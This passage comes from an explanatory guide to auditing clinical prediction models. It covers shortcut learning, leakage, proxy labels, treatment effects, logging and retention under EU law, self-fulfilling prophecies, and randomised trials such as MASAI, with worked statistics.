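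In an invented example, two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and 25 per cent of the first hospital's show pneumonia, compared with 5 per cent of the second's. A program ignores the lungs and gives every patient from the first hospital one score and every patient from the second a lower one. Its AUC is about 0.70 on the combined data but 0.5, no better than chance, within either hospital. Anyone with black-box access and the hospital names can therefore expose this shortcut quickly by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital.

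However, the auditor first has to suspect a particular attribute, and most datasets contain dozens of candidates. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) describe a way to rank them before anyone trains the diagnostic model. They rate each attribute, such as the clinic or the presence of a ruler in the picture, on utility and detectability. Utility is how much knowing the attribute would help in guessing the label, and detectability is how well a network can find the attribute in the image. An attribute that scores high on both and has no medical bearing on the disease is a likely shortcut.

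They measure utility as mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here Y is the label, A is the attribute, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. As an invented example, suppose half of the skin lesions in a dataset are malignant, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If 80 per cent of the malignant lesions and 20 per cent of the benign ones have a ruler beside them, knowing whether a ruler is present reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the utility is 0.28. If rulers were equally common in both groups, the utility would be 0.

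Detectability is harder to measure. Pavlak and colleagues show that the obvious method, training a network to predict the attribute from the image, can fail. They invented an attribute that had no effect on the images and assigned it more often to malignant lesions. A network still predicted it well above chance, because it could identify malignant lesions, which were more likely to have the attribute. The researchers therefore measure how much the network's prediction reveals about the attribute among images with the same label. This measure correctly showed that the invisible attribute was undetectable.

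Pavlak and colleagues then added visible marks to images and trained diagnostic networks on them. Marks with higher utility caused larger losses of accuracy when the researchers reversed the link between mark and disease. Among marks of equal utility, the more detectable ones usually did more damage. When the researchers applied the method to the real attributes of HAM10000, a well-known collection of skin images, it ranked the source of the image first, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink markings. They left out age, sex and the lesion's location on the body because these are medically relevant to skin cancer, a judgement the method can't make by itself.

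In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to text and tables and ranked the attributes of ISIC 2019, a larger collection of skin images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
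| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The networks could detect the original size even though the researchers had resized every image first. To estimate how much performance could suffer, the team trained networks on images with an equally predictive artificial mark, then tested them on images where the mark's correlation with the label was reversed. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since correlations rarely reverse completely in real hospitals.

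An audit that looked only at age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three main candidates. The zero for skin colour means that it doesn't help predict which lesions in the dataset are malignant. A network could still do badly on dark skin because it had few examples to learn from. The ranking also covers only recorded attributes, and few databases have a column for ECG electrodes.

Drenkow and colleagues rightly present the results as hypotheses. To find out whether a finished model uses one of these attributes, an auditor has to change the attribute and rerun the model, or compare patients who share it.

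### Leakage

Leakage means that a model's inputs contain information that comes from the answer, or that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. Some of the Epic sepsis model's apparent accuracy came from scores calculated after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Leakage can also occur in medical images. Pavlak and colleagues mention networks that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. Such a network identifies patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

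Answers can also leak when a developer divides the data into training and test sets. Participants in the knee study had 5.5 X-rays each on average. If one X-ray of a knee is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can recognise the knee and recall its pain score. Hill and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's X-rays in the same set. For the same reason, Pavlak and colleagues removed repeated images of the same lesion, which reduced their collection from 10,015 images to 7,387.

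To test for leakage, the auditor deletes every input with a time stamp later than the prediction, checks that no patient appears in both the training and test sets, and measures the accuracy again. Running the model silently on new patients is a better test, because later information does not yet exist when the model makes its prediction. A silent run also separates leakage from most shortcuts. A model that depended on future information gets worse at once, even in the hospital where it was trained, while one that depended on that hospital's portable X-ray machine continues to do well there. A silent run would not detect the chest drain leak, since patients continue to have X-rays after a drain goes in. To detect that kind of leak, the auditor has to test the model only on patients without a diagnosis.

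### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Developers often can't get the label they want, so they use a convenient substitute. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that using health costs as the measure in an algorithm for allocating health resources may put Black patients at a disadvantage. If hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, a model that predicts spending correctly will give the Black patients lower scores. More training data will only make the model reproduce the difference more exactly. Accuracy tests won't find the fault because they use the same label, so an auditor has to compare the health of patients with equal scores using a measure other than spending.

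Inaccurate labels can also make an accurate model look wrong. *Deep learning based phenotyping of medical images improves power for gene discovery* describes a network that looked for knee arthritis in 28,725 low-dose X-ray images. It found 3,016 cases, whereas hospital diagnosis codes gave only 1,085. Scoring the network against the codes would have suggested that at least 64 per cent of its positive results were wrong. The clinical team examined 100 of the people the codes had missed and confirmed signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed joint space. The researchers admit that these signs alone may not be enough for a diagnosis, so the true number of cases is uncertain, but the codes had clearly missed many people.

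Rereading a sample of disputed cases works if the new readers are better than the original ones, but sometimes they will share the same habits. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) studied labels for features of skin disease, including redness. Among images of the same disease, the odds that annotators had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. A network trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25, although it never received the patients' skin type.

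The researchers also tried confident learning, a common technique that flags a label when a trained model confidently disagrees with it. It flagged redness labels on dark skin 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as on light skin, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in any of three training runs. A network that has learned the annotators' habit will rarely contradict it, so this technique is poor at finding errors that all go in the same direction. The annotators may not have been careless, because redness is harder to see in a photograph of dark skin. But visible redness is the wrong label if a doctor wants to know about inflammation, and only an examination of the patient could show how wrong it is.

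### Past treatment

The hardest cause of a surprising result to detect is effective treatment. In an invented example, a hospital sends every pneumonia patient who has had a kidney transplant straight to intensive care, and 6 per cent of them die, compared with 10 per cent of other pneumonia patients. Without intensive care, 20 per cent of the transplant patients would have died. A network trained on the hospital's records will predict that pneumonia is less dangerous for patients who have had a transplant. This forecast is correct under current care, so testing it on held-out records will not reveal a problem. But if someone uses it to decide who can go home, transplant patients could lose the intensive care that keeps their death rate low.

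Leaving treatments out of a network's inputs can make the conditions that prompt them look safe, but including them can make the treatments look harmful. Drenkow and colleagues examined records of 34,386 intensive-care patients. The 40 features for predicting death included ventilators and drugs that raise blood pressure, such as dopamine and norepinephrine. Doctors give these treatments to the sickest patients, so a network is likely to associate them with death even if they save lives.

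An auditor can look for this by asking clinicians whether they treat any group differently, then comparing that group's outcomes with its outcomes in a place or period without the treatment. If the transplant patients do worse without it, treatment is the likely explanation. She needs to check that the patients were otherwise similar, which old records may not allow. Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the model also affects the outcomes.

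### A fall from 0.93 to 0.78

A hypothetical network reads the chest X-rays of patients admitted with pneumonia and predicts which of them will need intensive care within a week. Its AUC is 0.93 at the hospital that trained it but 0.78 at a second hospital. The auditor should start with the checks that take little effort and those that could change these figures.

| Test, in order | Result that would explain the fall | What it would mean |
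|---|---|---|
| Calculate the 95 per cent interval for the new AUC | It includes 0.93 | The fall may be chance, and the hospital needs more cases |
| Score some of the old hospital's X-rays on the new hospital's system | The scores differ from the originals | A fault in the installation or the image format |
| At the old hospital, remove X-rays from after the decision to transfer, and patients who were also in the training set | The old AUC falls to about 0.78 | Leakage, so the network was never as good as 0.93 |
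| Choose old patients who match the new ones in age and severity | The old AUC falls to about 0.78 | The network works as before, but the new patients are harder to tell apart |
| Ask doctors to judge from the notes who needed intensive care, whether or not they got it | The new AUC rises to about 0.93 | The new hospital's label measures something else, such as a shortage of beds |
| At the old hospital, calculate the AUC separately for bedside and standing X-rays | It is about 0.78 in each group | The network probably relies on the type of X-ray, a shortcut |
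| Compare the care of high-scoring patients at the two hospitals | Those who avoided intensive care at the new one had an early treatment that the old one lacks | Treatment probably changed the outcomes |

The number of cases matters more than people tend to expect. If the new hospital tested 100 patients, of whom 10 needed intensive care, the interval would be roughly 0.61 to 0.95, and the auditor could stop there for now. If it tested 600 patients, of whom 60 needed intensive care, the interval would be about 0.71 to 0.85, and the fall would need an explanation.

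The doctors should review patients from both hospitals, because the old hospital's AUC could be the one that changes. If it drops to 0.78 when measured against the doctors' judgement, while the new hospital's AUC stays the same, the network had learned which patients the old hospital tended to transfer, and those weren't always the patients in danger.

The result on bedside X-rays needs confirmation too. Staff X-ray patients in bed when they are too ill to stand, so recognising those images gives the network some legitimate information about how ill the patients are. The auditor could use the Data AUDIT ranking to look for other attributes that might explain the result, then crop or edit out whatever reveals the type of X-ray and see how much the scores change. If they hardly change, she should drop the claim that the network relies on the type of X-ray.

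The effect of treatment comes last because it is the hardest to establish. Suppose high-scoring patients at the new hospital get high-flow oxygen on the ward, and many of them never need intensive care. The network's scores may have been accurate about the danger, and better care would then have lowered the AUC. But these patients may have been less ill to begin with, which would again be confounding.

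Several causes can each account for part of the fall. Removing leaked X-rays might lower the old AUC to 0.88, leaving a difference of 0.10 to explain. The auditor shouldn't report these parts as exact shares, because the amount attributed to each cause can depend on the order of the tests.

If none of the tests explains the fall, the network may have learned a real signal that is weaker in the new patients, or a shortcut that nobody has thought of. The hospital could then retrain the network. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes Haoran Zhang, one of the study's researchers, advising hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough. The retrained network would need its own audit. The old hospital should have been suspicious of 0.93 and could have run the tests for leakage, labels and shortcuts on its own records before sending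 the network anywhere.

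## Keeping records that a later inquiry can use

Tests for leakage, shortcuts and the effects of treatment all need old inputs, the times of decisions and a record of what doctors did next. An inquiry ten years later into whether a risk score helped or harmed patients will need more than that, and the hospital has to store most of it on the day of the decision. For example, nobody can work out years later whether a radiologist looked at the score before or after she made up her mind.

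### What to store on the day

| Item | What an investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Model version with its weights, and the threshold for a positive result | Rerun the model on the same scan, or separate one version's results from the next one's |
| Inputs exactly as the model received them | Test whether an electrode or an out-of-date blood result changed the score |
| The score | Compare patients who had similar scores and different care |
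| Whether and when a clinician saw the score | Separate the score's influence from what the clinician would have done anyway |
| What the clinician did, and when | Estimate the effect of the biopsy or treatment |
| Overrides (decisions against the model's advice) and the reasons for them | Find out what happened to patients when doctors rejected the advice |
| An identifier that links to death and disease registries | Learn the outcome of patients who moved away or changed doctors |

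*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such records called MedLog, based on syslog, a format in which computers on a network record events. Each use of a model creates a record with nine fields: technical details of the run, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, internal by-products such as heat maps, the output, the outcome and any feedback. The software writes the first part before the model produces an answer, so even failed runs are recorded. Later messages carry the same identifier, so a hospital can add a patient's death to the record eight years after the model gave its score.

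None of the nine fields is reserved for recording whether a doctor saw the output. A hospital would have to work that out from its record system's audit log, which Noori and colleagues allow it to store under outcomes. This deserves its own field because a high score in the log may never have reached anyone, as one of their four pilots shows. An intensive care unit in Bern logged BEACON, a model that recalculates each patient's risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. After an alarm, the software suppresses further alarms for a while, and for longer if the patient stays at high risk. The team also found that 16.5 per cent of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors are already busy with the patient, and stopped sending those.

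Suppose an alarm prevents 10 deaths per 100 high-scoring patients when a doctor sees it, but doctors see only half of the alarms. An analyst who assumes doctors saw every alarm will conclude that seeing one prevents only 5 deaths per 100 patients, half the true number.

Noori and colleagues also used the Bern log to find a fault in how BEACON handled its inputs. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last blood test for lactate was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have taken the falling score as good news. Earlier researchers had looked for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one, but they excluded the times when measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs. Noori and colleagues could find it because the log recorded how old each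 result was.

To save space, the Bern team stored pointers to the hospital's database instead of copies of the data. That works for a three-month pilot, but pointers work only while the database stays in place. The hospital had moved to a new data system in 2024 and had to work out again which old variables matched which new ones. To support an inquiry ten years later, the hospital should either keep copies or check the pointers whenever it changes systems.

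A log also has to include the patients whom the model scored as low risk. In a pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, a model monitored 15 tetanus patients for signs of severe disease, and the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50 per cent. These records were enough to study the alerts, but a cancer clinic that did the same would have no record of the low scores, including those for the cancers the model missed.

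The Vietnamese pilot did record how clinicians responded to alerts, classing each alert as "handled" if the clinician interacted with it and "ignored" if not. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the most severely ill patients, perhaps because they were tired of alerts or already knew how ill these patients were. "Ignored" covers both alerts that a clinician read and rejected and alerts that were never opened. The log should distinguish the two, because only the first is an override.

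### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These logs must record, among other things, when each use began and ended and who verified the result. People investigating a missed cancer would also need to know who checked the result, but the article does not explicitly require this record for a model that reads CT scans.

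These duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and, according to the law firm CMS, on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Cooley, another law firm, reports that the amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties may change again before they start, because the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

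According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, hospitals and other users must keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. For a six-year cancer forecast, the appropriate period is arguably at least six years. But the article does not mention how long a disease takes to appear, so a hospital that wants to save money can cite the six-month minimum.

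Developers have to keep documents for much longer. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires them to keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and certain approvals for ten years after the system goes on the market. These documents do not record patients' scores, and the list does not mention the model's weights. Because the ten years start at launch, if a clinic uses a model launched in 2028 on a patient in 2033, the developer may discard the documents in 2038, a year before anyone can check a six-year forecast.

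Device law is better on this point because it requires manufacturers to keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 years for implants, according to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*. The Johner Institute notes that the ten-year minimum is twice the previous one.

For each implant, the regulation (EUR-Lex, 2017) requires the manufacturer to supply a card with the device's name, model, serial number and lot number, and the hospital to give it to the patient with her identity on it. Simple items such as screws and dental fillings are exempt. If a batch of heart valves turns out to be faulty twenty years later, a patient can check whether she has one of them. The rule covers only implants, so a patient sent home because of a model's score gets no card. A line in her medical record with the model's name,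 version and score would let her make the same kind of check, at almost no cost.

### Retention periods and slow diseases

The table below compares the legal periods with the time some outcomes take to appear, assuming the developer's ten years start on the day of the decision.

| Outcome | Known after about | Hospital's log, kept for six months | Developer's documents, kept for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
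| Death after an intensive-care alarm | 28 days | Available | Available |
| Lung cancer in a six-year forecast | 6 years | Gone | Available |
| Heart disease in a ten-year forecast | 10 years | Gone | About to expire |
| Injury to a patient's child, as with diethylstilbestrol | Often 15 years or more | Gone | Gone |

The legal minimum for keeping logs is therefore adequate for intensive care but nearly useless for screening. A clinic that uses ten-year forecasts should probably keep its core records for at least fifteen years, because after the ten years are up, researchers still need time to notice a problem, get permission to use the data and analyse it.

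Storage costs are a weak argument against keeping these records. The largest of the MedLog pilots recorded 2,914,264 predictions of whether patients in New York would miss their appointments. Assuming two kilobytes per record, the whole log would take about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A CT scan with 52 million points takes about 100 megabytes at two bytes per point, but hospitals already store scans for other reasons. A network with ten million weights takes about 40 megabytes, and the hospital needs only one copy of each version. Large language models and their reasoning traces need far more space. When a model runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital also has to get the vendor to keep old versions.

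Noori and colleagues suggest keeping summaries for a long time and detailed traces for a shorter time, or storing detailed traces only for a sample of patients or when something looks risky. That is sensible for heat maps and internal calculations, but it would be a mistake for the core items, because an analyst who has full records only of high-risk patients has no lower-risk patients to compare them with.

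Privacy is a more serious objection. The log combines a patient's identity with her medical data and traces of what her doctor did, and the longer it exists, the more likely it is to leak. Noori and colleagues add that detailed records could help an attacker find out whose data a model was trained on, or copy the model itself. Deleting the identifiers would solve most of the problem, but then nobody could link the log to a death registry. The usual compromise is to replace names with codes and store the key separately. The Bern team used coded data, encrypted it and moved it to a secure research environment for analysis.

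Doctors may also dislike a permanent record of every warning they dismissed, especially if lawyers could use it later. If they start clicking "accept" on everything, the override field will no longer show when they disagreed with the system. A hospital could reduce this risk by telling staff in advance who may see their entries and why.

### What adverse-event reports miss

American regulators rely heavily on reports of harm. MAUDE, a public database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report, while reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. A report gives the device, manufacturer, type of event, some dates and a short description.

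Researchers have trouble finding the reports about AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that the naming systems for medical devices have no codes specific to AI. Automated text analysis proved too inaccurate, so the researchers had to screen reports by hand. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) retrieved reports by manufacturer and device name, then sorted them by type of problem. The main software category covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, so it doesn't distinguish a network's bad prediction from a crashed screen.

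Many of the reports that researchers find are incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices and found that important fields were often blank or contained "No information". It counted "Not applicable" as a completed entry, so it may have understated how much information was missing.

Even complete reports would not show how often a device does harm. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (2021) points out that MAUDE can't be used to estimate how common an event is, because many events go unreported. The database also doesn't count the times a device worked properly. A decision log records every use, so it can supply the missing total.

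Incident reporting works worst when nobody connects the harm with the model. If Sybil gives a low score and the patient goes home, the software has worked as designed and no one has a reason to file a report. If she dies of lung cancer in the eighth year after the scan, her doctor will see a cancer death and may not know that a model once scored her scan. Incident reports are good at catching an infusion pump that delivers ten times the intended dose, but detecting a slightly wrong risk score means comparing large groups of patients, which requires logs.

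### Waiting for the answers

A hospital that monitors a model after deployment compares the model's predictions with what happened. The New York team could do this quickly because it knew on the day whether a patient had turned up. Within eight months, it found that the model's AUC fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather. A hospital using Sybil will have to wait six years to fully check a prediction made today.

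Checking a model's results early can be misleading. Suppose a clinic scores 1,000 people, of whom 10 are diagnosed with lung cancer within a year and another 30 within six years. The model gave high scores to 9 of the first 10 but only 12 of the other 30, so it seems to catch 90 per cent of cancers after one year but only 53 per cent after six. The early figure is correct for cancers diagnosed within a year, but it would be wrong to count the other 990 people as healthy, because 30 of them are diagnosed later.

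In the meantime, the clinic can monitor what it knows immediately, such as the age of its patients, the type of scanner and the share of high scores. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the predictions have become worse.

Monitoring can also raise false alarms when outcomes arrive quickly. The Bern team compared BEACON's AUC in men and women over successive 18-day periods, using a running total that grows when the difference stays larger than expected. In early February 2026, the difference in predicting circulatory failure reached 0.31, and the running total briefly passed its warning level. Noori and colleagues attributed the spike to small numbers of patients. This is reasonable because the whole pilot included only 64 women, although the model was also somewhat less accurate for women over the full period.

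### When a prediction changes the outcome

Accuracy after deployment can be a bad guide to whether a model helps, even with plenty of patients and fast outcomes, as it was at the hypothetical hospital that withheld radiotherapy. Suppose developers trained a model where patients with a certain condition rarely got treatment. At a new hospital, it predicts a 90 per cent risk of death for 100 such patients and flags them as hopeless. That hospital has been treating everyone, and only 50 of the 100 would die with treatment. Doctors believe the model and withhold treatment, so 90 die, which matches the prediction but is 40 more deaths than there would have been with treatment.

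The model forecast 90 deaths, which was far too high before doctors used it. Doctors then recreated the conditions in which it was trained, and 40 more patients died, so the forecast is now exactly right.

The reverse happens when a warning is useful. Another model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would die with ordinary care. Because of the warnings, they receive a treatment that reduces the number of deaths to 20. Eighty of the 100 warnings now look like false alarms, although 40 of those 80 patients would have died without them. For each model, the table also includes 100 unflagged patients, 10 of whom die in any case. All the figures are invented.

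| | "Hopeless" flag, before use | After | Useful warning, before use | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 50 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Deaths among 100 other patients | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

A hospital that withdrew models whenever their AUC fell would keep the first and drop the second.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call the first kind a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy and suggest "beneficial self-defeating" for the second. They work out when a change in AUC does reveal what happened. In their setting, the model divides patients into two groups, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Using the model therefore changes the care of only one group, and a rise in AUC means that the outcomes of the two groups have moved further apart. Someone who knows which group's care changed can then tell whether it did better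 or worse.

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The "hopeless" flag belongs in the first row and the useful warning in the last. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that harmful models can gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. But hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and the mix of patients changes over time. The researchers recommend the table only for judging afterwards whether a model that a hospital introduced without proper testing may have done harm.

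They suggest that a low AUC like the one Wong and colleagues measured for Epic's sepsis model could partly be a sign of success. This is possible in principle, but sepsis is a doubtful example because sepsis alerts can also inflate a model's measured accuracy.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds a distinction that helps explain why doctors don't learn from such cases. A prediction is "transformative" if it changes the outcome, and "operative" if it changes only how the same outcome comes about. If treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, 50 of the 90 patients who died untreated would have died even with treatment, and the other 40 died because of the prediction. Their records look the same, so a doctor who reviews all 90 deaths will find nothing that contradicts the model.

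A model can also affect its own inputs. In Bern, the chance of a lactate test within four hours was 74 per cent after a BEACON alarm, compared with 60 per cent at other times. Noori and colleagues caution that the patient's condition could have prompted both the alarm and the test. But if alarms lead to tests, patients with high scores get fresh results, while those with low scores may go longer without a test, which lowers their scores further. Because of this kind of change, Habli and colleagues argued that a safety assessment made before deployment can't be final, and that hospitals should keep recording how a system alters clinical practice.

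### Monitoring care as well as accuracy

van Amsterdam and colleagues would have hospitals monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes. They complain that guidance from both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency concentrates on predictive performance. Treatment is especially worth monitoring when outcomes are slow. In the "hopeless" example, the share of flagged patients who get treatment drops from 100 per cent to zero as soon as doctors start to follow the model. The log would show this within days, and someone could ask whether there was good evidence for withholding treatment before many patients had died.

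Retraining the model on recent records would make things worse, since it would learn from deaths that its own predictions had caused. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and separating out patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Both steps need a log that shows who saw the prediction and what they did. The second step yields some evidence of how such patients do with treatment. However, doctors probably make exceptions for patients who look stronger than their scores suggest, so the results will tend to make the treatment look more effective than it is. Giving influenced outcomes less weight also leaves less usable data as more hospitals adopt the model.

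A better solution, which van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, is to build models that estimate the outcome both with and without the treatment. Most prediction models estimate what will happen under whatever care patients used to get. For the patients flagged as hopeless, the recommended kind of model would give a risk of death of 50 per cent with treatment and 90 per cent without it, and few doctors who saw both numbers would withhold treatment. Few hospitals have the data these models need, which must come from large randomised trials or from records detailed enough to rule out hidden confounding.

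Even a model of this kind needs testing in use, because doctors may misread or ignore it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is to choose at random which caregivers can see the predictions, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

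## Randomising the use of a model and following patients

A clinic could find out whether Sybil helps its patients by tossing a coin for each one. If it lands heads, the radiologist sees the score, and if tails, she reads the scan without it. After enough tosses, the two groups will contain about the same share of heavy smokers and of people with every other risk, including risks nobody thought to record. Any later difference in deaths must then come from the use of the score or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

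A randomised comparison doesn't require examining the model's internals. It covers every step from the score to the patient's outcome, including whether the radiologist looked at the score, whether she believed it and what effect the biopsy had. The result is an average for the group and doesn't show which step made the difference.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. PRAIM did not assign women at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and recruiting more women would not have removed such a difference.

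### Patients, doctors or hospitals

Randomising individual patients gives the most information per patient, but the model can also influence the care of patients in the control group. A radiologist who has seen Sybil flag faint nodules in one patient may look harder for them in the next, whose score she can't see. The control group then gets part of the benefit, and the trial understates the effect. Randomising doctors reduces this problem, and randomising hospitals reduces it further.

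The disadvantage is that patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The number of patients needed grows by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose 40 doctors have 400 patients each and ρ is only 0.01. The factor is about 5, so the 16,000 patients provide as much information as 3,200 randomised individually. Hospitals that all want the model can instead start using it in a random order, and those still waiting serve as the control group.

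A few studies avoid separate groups by reading every mammogram both ways. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Swedish study of this kind with 55,581 women. This design is an efficient way to count the cancers each method finds. But doctors treat a cancer whichever reading found it, so nobody can learn what would have happened to the woman if they had relied on the other reading alone.

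### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need the second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites, and 172 declined to take part. After a radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image system randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

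In the AI group, a deep-learning program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could look at the mammogram unmarked and then turn on marks around suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

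The women did not know their group, but the radiologists did. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to choose which group to read. This kept the best readers from ending up mostly in one group, although what the radiologists learned from the software may have affected their control readings.

Transpara failed to process the mammograms of 342 women in the AI group, who got standard reading instead. Repeat images also led to 26 women in the AI group getting standard reading and 30 in the control group getting AI. The researchers counted all these women in their assigned groups. This is the usual rule because images the software cannot process may come from unusual patients, and removing them from only one group would undo the balance created by randomisation.

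The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening test and before the next one is due. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that these cancers are more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening. Counting them also helps show whether extra detection is useful, because finding a harmless tumour that would never cause symptoms can't lower their number.

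Hernström and colleagues reported the early results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the interval cancers after two years. The counts of 82 and 93 come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
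|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The best-established benefit is the 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload. Lång and colleagues estimated from the first 80,000 women that this cut would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. Cancer detection rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51), with almost no increase in false alarms.

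Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and it would appear even if some of them were harmless. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5 per cent. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 per cent.

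MASAI tested a whole procedure, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the triage, the scores or the marks. Radiologists also often overruled the software. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, yet they recalled only 39 per cent of that group. A clinic with less experienced readers might get different results from the same program.

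### The 12 per cent in the headlines

In a randomised trial of AI-supported mammography, the AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, a difference of 11 cases. With counts this small, two identical procedures would typically differ by about 13 cases. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up in about 41 per cent of such trials (p = 0.41). A 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. However, AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* and The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* both claim that AI-assisted screening reduces interval cancers, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases".

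The trial's main purpose was to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading is not much worse than reading without AI. The researchers decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20 per cent more interval cancers because AI would save so much reading. So the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it had to stay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which is compatible with a range from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more.

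So the trial passed only narrowly. By the usual formula for such an interval, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past 1.20. If both groups had had the same number, the interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.35, and the trial would have failed. It was too small to show non-inferiority unless the AI group had fewer interval cancers, through either a real benefit or luck. The claim of non-inferiority is still probably right, because a procedure that found 76 more cancers is unlikely to miss more of the dangerous ones.

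Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the comparisons are descriptive and overlap heavily, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

A trial meant to confirm the 12 per cent would have to be far larger. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two groups, the number of women needed in each is

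n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

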